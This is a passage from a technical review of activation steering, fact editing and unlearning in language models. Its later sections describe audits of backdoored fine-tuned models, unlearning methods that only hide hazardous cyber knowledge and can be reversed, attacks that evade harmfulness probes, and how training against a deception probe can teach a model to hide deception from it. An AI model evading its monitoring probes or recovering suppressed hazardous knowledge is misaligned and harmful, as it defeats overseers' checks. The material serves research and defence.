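In AxBench, directions merely read off from activations did not beat LoRA, and not all trained activation edits did either. LoReFT scored 0.126 higher than LoRA, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.072 lower. A plain vector trained to make the example responses more likely had the lowest score of all the methods, 0.026.

That last result is probably due more to the setup than to constant vectors. Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors for 500 AxBench concepts on Gemma 2 2B and scored 0.867, compared with 0.914 for LoRA. They used different instructions and shorter answers, so these scores can't be compared directly with those in the table above, but the gap between the two methods is small.

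*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) tests more directly how much the choice of direction matters. It compares constant vectors added at the same layer of Gemma 2 9B. Difference-in-means scored 0.322, a vector trained on the example responses scored 0.633, and a vector trained to reproduce the activations of a prompted model scored 0.903. Since the form of the edit was the same each time, activations can be a good place to intervene even when difference-in-means, the obvious way of reading a concept from them, gives a poor steering vector. On Gemma 2 2B, the same three methods scored 0.178, 0.504 and 0.311, so training a vector to imitate activations isn't always best.

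### Better-chosen SAE features

The poor result for SAEs is surprising because the concepts were originally labels of SAE features. Wu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help.

They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which the feature fired, then tested how well a threshold on that share predicted each tag. They dropped tags with too few posts, as well as features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches between features and tags.

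On Gemma 2 9B, the features matched to several of the sites scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen fairly call their work a partial rebuttal, but the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because they took LoRA's score from the original benchmark and didn't train it on the new concepts. Those concepts seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept score, the only part of the overall score that depends on the label. That is good evidence that the new labels fit, but not that SAEs would match LoRA on the same concepts.

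They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, while they chose a strength for each. But AxBench reports that it also chose a strength for each concept, so the choice of strength is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The method also selects for concepts that the SAE represents well. A developer usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it, but the SAE may not have one, as with many London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful for checking labels than in products.

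### Learning from prompts

A prompt also works by changing activations, so researchers can study what it does to them. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same response through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed some tokens' activations a lot and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore made the strength depend on the activation:

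h ← h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, w and b determine how much of it each token gets, and α is the overall strength. If w·h + b is 3 at one token and −2 at the next, the edit adds 3αz to the first activation and leaves the second unchanged.

The best version, A-PSR, makes this edit at every layer and learns to reproduce the prompted activations. At the same layers of the benchmark, it scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting, but the smaller model's responses became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

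A-PSR didn't consistently beat prompting on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions about format and language, but the two worked well together. On Gemma 2 9B, using a single-layer version of the edit alongside the prompt raised accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral 7B, it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5%, though the answers became less coherent.

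Steering may also be harder for users to override than prompting. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu and colleagues trained steering vectors with RePS, a method that learns from preferences between responses. These vectors narrowed the gap between steering and prompting on four sizes of Gemma model. When used to suppress a concept, they also kept working under attacks in the user's prompt that made the model ignore an instruction to avoid that concept.

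AxBench may overstate how well prompting works compared with steering, because most of its concepts are easy to ask for in a prompt. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that prompting remained the best method on AxBench, but that steering within a subspace of several directions beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models it studied. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench's concepts, which came from SAE features, are often too narrow and aren't organised by subject or level of detail.

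Most of this evidence comes from small models. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) extends the benchmark to Qwen2.5-32B, but with only 100 concepts. If prompting keeps improving with model size, as it did between the two Gemma models, steering methods will have to perform better to match it.

### Side effects

AxBench does not measure whether steering towards a concept such as baseball makes a model worse at maths or more willing to help with crimes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness and refusals, as well as on relevance and fluency. It combined eleven measures of side effects into one score. On both Gemma 2 models, no steering method made the model express the concepts more strongly than prompting did without also causing larger side effects.

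The next table gives some of their results for Gemma 2 2B on 50 concepts. The first three columns give changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained when the researchers used Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts instead of English ones.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
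|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

LoRA also reduced relevance more than prompting did, so the problem isn't limited to steering activations. Difference-in-means had the worst trade-off, since it lost more in relevance and fluency together than it gained in concept score. The combined score weights all eleven measures equally, but the ranking of methods changes from one measure to another, so a developer who cares mainly about maths, for example, might rank them differently.

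Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied how steering a model towards one behaviour affects others. They used difference-in-means to derive a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours, including conciseness, initiative and refusal. They steered three models towards one behaviour at a time, at five strengths, and had a language model grade the answers for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

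Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed the grades by about 0.007. Much of this was one broad pattern, with about 64% of the variance lying along a single scale from long, helpful explanations to terse answers.

Developers sometimes use the cosine similarity between two steering vectors to judge whether one will interfere with the other. This measure explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best refinement of it explained 23%. Cosine similarity can't do much better because it is the same from A to B as from B to A, while the side effects often differ. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less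 thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Vectors with low similarity to the refusal direction could still affect refusals.

Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by using one vector to steer and a different one to read:

predicted effect of A on B = r_B · (W v_A)

Here v_A is the steering vector for A, and r_B is a probe for B at a later layer. W is a matrix, fitted on ordinary runs, that predicts the later layer's activation from the earlier layer's. Suppose v_A is (1, 0), r_B is (0, 1), and W turns v_A into (0.5, −1). The cosine between v_A and r_B is 0 because they are perpendicular. But the predicted effect on B is −1, so steering towards A should suppress B.

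For the tenth of effects that this method predicted would be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting the size of an effect, which depended mostly on how sensitive behaviour B was to steering in general. So probes can help predict what a steering vector will do, although they make poor steering vectors themselves.

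### Reliability across models

A steering method that works on one model may fail on another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had usually tested these methods on only a few models.

Two of the methods try to compress a prompt's worked examples into a vector. For instance, the prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with a new country. To make a task vector, the researcher saves an activation from a run on this prompt. The researcher then inserts it into a run on a prompt without the examples, hoping the model will still name the capital. A function vector is a sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, which the researcher adds to the activation.

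Da Silva and colleagues compared task vectors and function vectors with giving the model five examples in its prompt. Task vectors reached at least 90% of the accuracy from five examples in 35% of the combinations of model and task. Function vectors did so in 20% with their default settings and in 52% after an extensive search for better ones.

The failures don't follow a simple pattern. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven of the larger models, but how well function vectors worked showed no clear relationship with model size. Function vectors are supposed to work because a few attention heads carry information about the task, but when one version of Mistral 7B had to name capitals, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total.

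The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more truthful by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. On a test of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to most of the other models, and it lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

Da Silva and colleagues didn't test difference-in-means or trained edits such as LoReFT, so these failure rates don't apply to those methods. The rates are still a reason for caution about AxBench, which used two models from the same family.

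### Choosing a method

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates ways of adapting a model on eight criteria. The table shows the ratings for four of them. A "mixed" rating can also mean that there is too little evidence.

| Method | Reversibility | Computing cost | Specificity | Composability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | good | good | mixed | good |
| Full fine-tuning | poor | poor | poor | poor |
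| LoRA | good | good | mixed | good |
| Difference-in-means and similar | good | good | good | mixed |
| Trained activation edits | good | mixed | good | mixed |
| SAE features | good | poor | good | mixed |

They call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". The ratings all come from earlier papers, and some are based on much more measurement than others.

The reversibility ratings follow from how the methods work, and researchers rarely test them. Steering rates no higher than LoRA, since a developer can remove either. Even full fine-tuning is easy to undo if the developer kept a copy of the original weights.

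The cost ratings are better supported, but they depend on whether setup or per-request computation matters more. A difference-in-means vector needs only a few runs of the model, whereas training an SAE can take billions of activations, unless someone has already published one for that model. Prompting needs no training, but the model has to process the extra text with every request. The steering prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* averaged 93 tokens. A LoRA merged into the weights, or a constant vector stored as a bias, adds no tokens to the prompt.

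Specificity means changing the intended behaviour and little else. For difference-in-means, Ostermann and colleagues cite a measurement in which steering lowered general-knowledge test scores by only 2% to 4%. But a knowledge test can't detect most of the changes that Ong and colleagues found, so "mixed" would be a better rating. The evidence for trained edits is that developers can choose which layers and positions to edit, and the evidence for SAEs is that their features have narrow meanings. Neither is a measurement of side effects, and in tests by Yang and colleagues, LoReFT reduced relevance more than LoRA did.

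Composability, the ability to combine several changes without interference, has the least evidence. The rating for LoRA relies on studies that combined separately trained modules, although Ostermann and colleagues say elsewhere that this remains difficult to do cleanly. One of the results they cite for steering, by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, came from adding differences between weights, not activations.

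It is usually best to try a prompt first, because it needs no training data or access to the model's internals, and it had the fewest side effects relative to the strength of its effect. Steering is worth using if users may try to override the prompt, if the developer needs finer control over strength, or if a prompt alone isn't enough and can be combined with steering. A trained edit will usually do better than a difference-in-means vector when there are plenty of examples, but the choice is less clear when there are only a few, since Yang and colleagues found that A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 lost much more of their effect than difference-in-means did when training data was scarce. A weight update is the better choice if the model doesn't yet have the ability the developer wants, as with the writing systems that early versions of OLMo-2 hadn't learned.

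## Weight changes guided by activations

A developer can also study a model's activations to decide what to change in its weights. The oldest methods of this kind replace one factual association in a language model, such as the city where a landmark stands, without retraining the whole model.

### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the activations that carry a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

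1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one position, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

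Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject while the model processes its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

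### Rewriting one matrix

They tested this explanation with a weight edit called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. A key k is the list of neuron values at the last token of a subject's name, and the value Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. It averages the neuron values over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". The average is the key k\*.
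2. Gradient descent finds a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. A formula changes W so that k\* produces v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix that summarises the keys found in ordinary text. It steers the edit away from directions that other keys use heavily.

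Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and the value (1, 0) leads to "Seattle" and (0, 1) to "Paris". The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and the key of Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, is (0.6, 0.8). If W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), it turns both keys into (1, 0). With only these two keys in C, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the market's key, and Λ is (−1, 1). The new matrix has the rows (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75). It turns the Space Needle's key into (0, 1) and still turns the market's key into (1, 0). If the formula had used k\* in place of C⁻¹k\*, the market's value would have become (0.4, 0.6), and the model would have placed the market in Paris too. A real model has far more keys than dimensions, so every edit slightly changes the values of some other keys.

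ROME is closer to activation editing than it first appears, because its second step is an activation edit, trained by gradient descent much like LoReFT's. The formula only stores this edit in the weights, so that it takes effect whenever the subject's name comes up.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts that the model initially considered unlikely:

| GPT-2 XL | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the prompt is rephrased | Keeps the true answer for similar subjects |
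|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but also led it to apply the fact to other subjects, which ROME mostly avoided. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also generated the claim that he had invented the first vaccine. But ROME's edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

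### Where tracing points and where editing works

If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

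Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Edits in the middle layers tend to work, but they also work for facts that tracing locates in other layers.

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance presumably came from that one layer, which left little for tracing to explain. The other experiments are more convincing. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the editing method was finetuning and the task was designed to resemble tracing, with the edited model having to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

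Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute, because information builds up gradually in the residual stream. This counts against the unstated premise in *ReFT*'s argument that an edit is more powerful if it acts where the meaning is. Tracing found where activations carried a fact, but this was little help in choosing which layer to change. It did draw attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best on average. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and fairly small models.

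### Related facts and repeated edits

When an edit changes one fact in a model, the model's answers about facts that depend on it should change too. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives examples from RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests these effects. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model's answer about the profession of Prince's sibling should change. So should its answer about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded the label. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

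*SUIT* (2025) introduces an editing method of the same name and compares it with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, two successors of ROME, on 100 single edits. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). AlphaEdit restricts changes to a "null space", so the matrix's output stays the same for keys the developer wants to protect.

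| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences of the edit | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Facts about the new sibling | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Prince described indirectly, as a founder | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Another name for Prince | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other facts about Prince stay the same | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

MEMIT scored only 0.13 when the question just used another name, so many of its edits may have failed outright. *PropMEND* (2025) points out that a model can answer some questions of this kind by copying the new name from the edit, so even the better scores can overstate how well the edits worked.

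*CaKE* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the zeros. To name the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model must first work out that the founder is Prince. If it does so only after the edited layer, the edited matrix never receives Prince's key, and later layers give the answer from before the edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a method that, in Llama 3 8B, beat the best earlier one by 6.3% on two-step questions like this and 15.8% on four-step ones. However, the researchers gave every method a list of the other facts in the chain that had to change, which a developer would have to work out in advance.

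Repeated edits can also ruin a model. In *LyapLock* (2025), most methods left Llama 3 scoring near zero on almost all of six general language tests after 2,000 consecutive edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link this to the directions along which each weight matrix has its largest effects. The model's general abilities declined as repeated edits gradually disrupted those directions. Protecting the directions preserved the abilities much better, even over 20,000 edits. The method in *LyapLock*, which limits how much each edit may disturb existing knowledge, maintained good performance after 10,000 edits. Editors can therefore avoid the collapse, but not by relying only on the local formula.

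### Steering a model while it learns

Researchers can also use activations to guide ordinary fine-tuning. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They found that fine-tuning often moved activations along these vectors. The further the activations moved, the more strongly the model tended to show the trait afterward (correlations of 0.76 to 0.97).

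To prevent the movement, they added the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. For example, suppose the model starts at 0 along the "evil" direction and fitting the training data requires a value of 4. Without steering, the weights learn to supply all 4. If the vector adds 3, the weights learn only 1, which is all that remains after the vector is removed. The vector's strength matters, because if it adds 6, the weights learn −2.

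*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes the procedure in detail:

1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers each question twice, once under a system prompt such as "You are an evil assistant" and once under a neutral one.
2. A judge scores both answers for the trait. The researchers keep the pair only if the evil answer scores at least 50 and the neutral one less than 50.
3. They compute a difference-in-means vector from the evil and neutral answers, using only the activations at the answers' own tokens.
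4. They add the resulting vector at a single layer while a LoRA learns from 4,681 answers that the model wrote under evil prompts. The vector and the original weights stay frozen.

Chen and colleagues reported that this made models acquire the traits less strongly, and that it preserved general ability better than subtracting the vector after training. Vectors of this kind steered poorly in AxBench. They may work better here because they only have to replace part of what the weights would otherwise learn, rather than produce good answers by themselves.

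A steering vector has the opposite effect when it is applied to the model that writes the training data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a steered model wrote sequences of numbers, and researchers fine-tuned another model on them. Within 1,000 steps, the second model's activations had shifted in a direction similar to the vector's. The similarity was above 0.5 for every trait with LoRA and above 0.3 with full fine-tuning. Random vectors also transferred, so a direction can pass from activations into weights without having a meaning that people can name.

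Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes directions from the activations at chosen layers during training instead of adding them. The model can't reduce its errors by using the erased concepts, so it has to learn the task some other way. The developer stops erasing the directions after training.

The researchers mainly tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. They found candidate directions with principal components and sparse autoencoders, read the texts that activated them, and chose those that seemed related to the unwanted behaviour. Erasing these directions reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was learning.

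This supports the argument from meaning better than LoReFT's results do, because people chose the directions by interpreting them. But it doesn't favour activations over weights as the place for a lasting change, since the developer keeps the weights rather than the activations.

### Neurons that fine-tuning reuses

The second study by Shone and Dunlap uses individual neurons to guide and inspect weight changes. They used the neurons' output vectors as steering vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words they promote. Steering with the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods.

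Shone and Dunlap's result shows that readable neurons can be useful for steering without labelled examples, but it doesn't show that they match the best trained edits. The result seems to conflict with AxBench, where vectors trained on examples did much better than vectors read off from activations. But Shone and Dunlap call any tool "trained" if it needs a learned dictionary or labelled examples, which could include difference-in-means.

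They also compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in models that acquired backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits passed on through unrelated data. In these models, fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from the original training. If this holds generally, a label for a neuron in the original model also helps explain what fine-tuning did to it.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results of a study that tested whether this is useful in practice. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 68 models with LoRA additions, 58 of which had a hidden behaviour, and tried to identify what each had learned. In audits of those 58, it was right 40% of the time when it could only read the models' outputs, 61% when it could also push activations along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it had neuron readings as well.

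One model talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. The neurons themselves account for the last 14 points of the improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, although it had descriptions of the training to check them against.

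### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Developers sometimes train models to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into computers. They usually judge success by the model's score on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The researchers used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. According to 新智元, some unlearned models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing, when they had to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

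The methods hide answers in two main ways. Some work like a backdoor, in which text about cybersecurity disturbs the activations. With two of these methods, K-FADE and CUT, much of the disturbance was a shift in one direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The share was below half before the removal, so the count of 14 models probably misses some that still have the knowledge.

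Other methods, including gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, suppress the answer near the end of the model, after the middle layers have apparently computed it. Neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and up to hundreds of times as active with TAR. In a few of the unlearned models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons restored some correct answers to first place.

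Earlier studies had raised this suspicion. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from those. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, also from 2024, examined RMU, a method that trains the activations directly. RMU mostly fills the residual stream with "junk" when the text is hazardous. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence and much of its hazardous knowledge.

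Prompts alone can also recover knowledge that a model seems to have forgotten. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a Microsoft Research study in which researchers did this by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. The highest recovery rate was 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

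Some methods redirect the activations for unwanted material rather than trying to remove the material from the model. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) moves these activations to a region where the model responds that it can't answer. This may be enough if users can reach the model only through a company's website. It offers much less protection if the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then look for the shift and reverse it.

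Removing knowledge properly may require many changes. According to 新智元, the model in the companion study by Shone and Dunlap lost 15 of 18 tested facts only after the researchers changed between 44 and 273 neurons for each. When they targeted the fact that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead. ROME needs to change only one matrix because it overrides a fact, which doesn't require finding everything that contributes to it.

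### Training on an internal reading

Developers increasingly rely on activations to check what models are doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic wants to inspect activations directly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. If a probe detects something like deception, an obvious next step is to penalise the model during training whenever the probe's score is high.

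Training that penalizes a probe's deception score can make a model deceive less, or make it represent deception in a way the probe misses. Suppose the probe reads the first number of an activation, while later layers act on the sum of the first two. If training moves "deceive" from (2, 0) to (0, 2), the probe's score falls from 2 to 0, but the behaviour stays the same because the sum is still 2. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, keeping one linear score at zero leaves 4,095 dimensions free. The probe was informative before this training partly because the model had not been rewarded for evading it.

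There is some evidence that such activations exist in real models. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would get harmful answers without being detected by harmfulness probes. They could often reduce the probes' detection rate from 100% to 0% while 90% of the attacks still worked. They changed the inputs rather than the weights, so this doesn't show that ordinary training would also produce activations that evade the probes. RMU is closer to the case in question because it trains activations directly, and it left much of the knowledge it was meant to remove in place.

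Persona vectors and concept ablation don't reward the model for a low reading, so they should put less pressure on it to evade the measurement. But if an unwanted trait helps with the training task and the developer erases its usual direction, the model may still learn to express the trait along another direction. A low reading on the erased direction would then be weak evidence that the trait is gone.

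Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some readings out of training and using them only as checks. These checks should rely on different layers or methods, since a second probe for the same direction would probably fail along with the first. Developers can also use a reading to find the cause of a behaviour and correct the data, as Anthropic's researchers did when they used descriptions of activations to find the faulty examples behind the unexpected Russian replies. Training on corrected data gives the model no direct reward for changing the reading.
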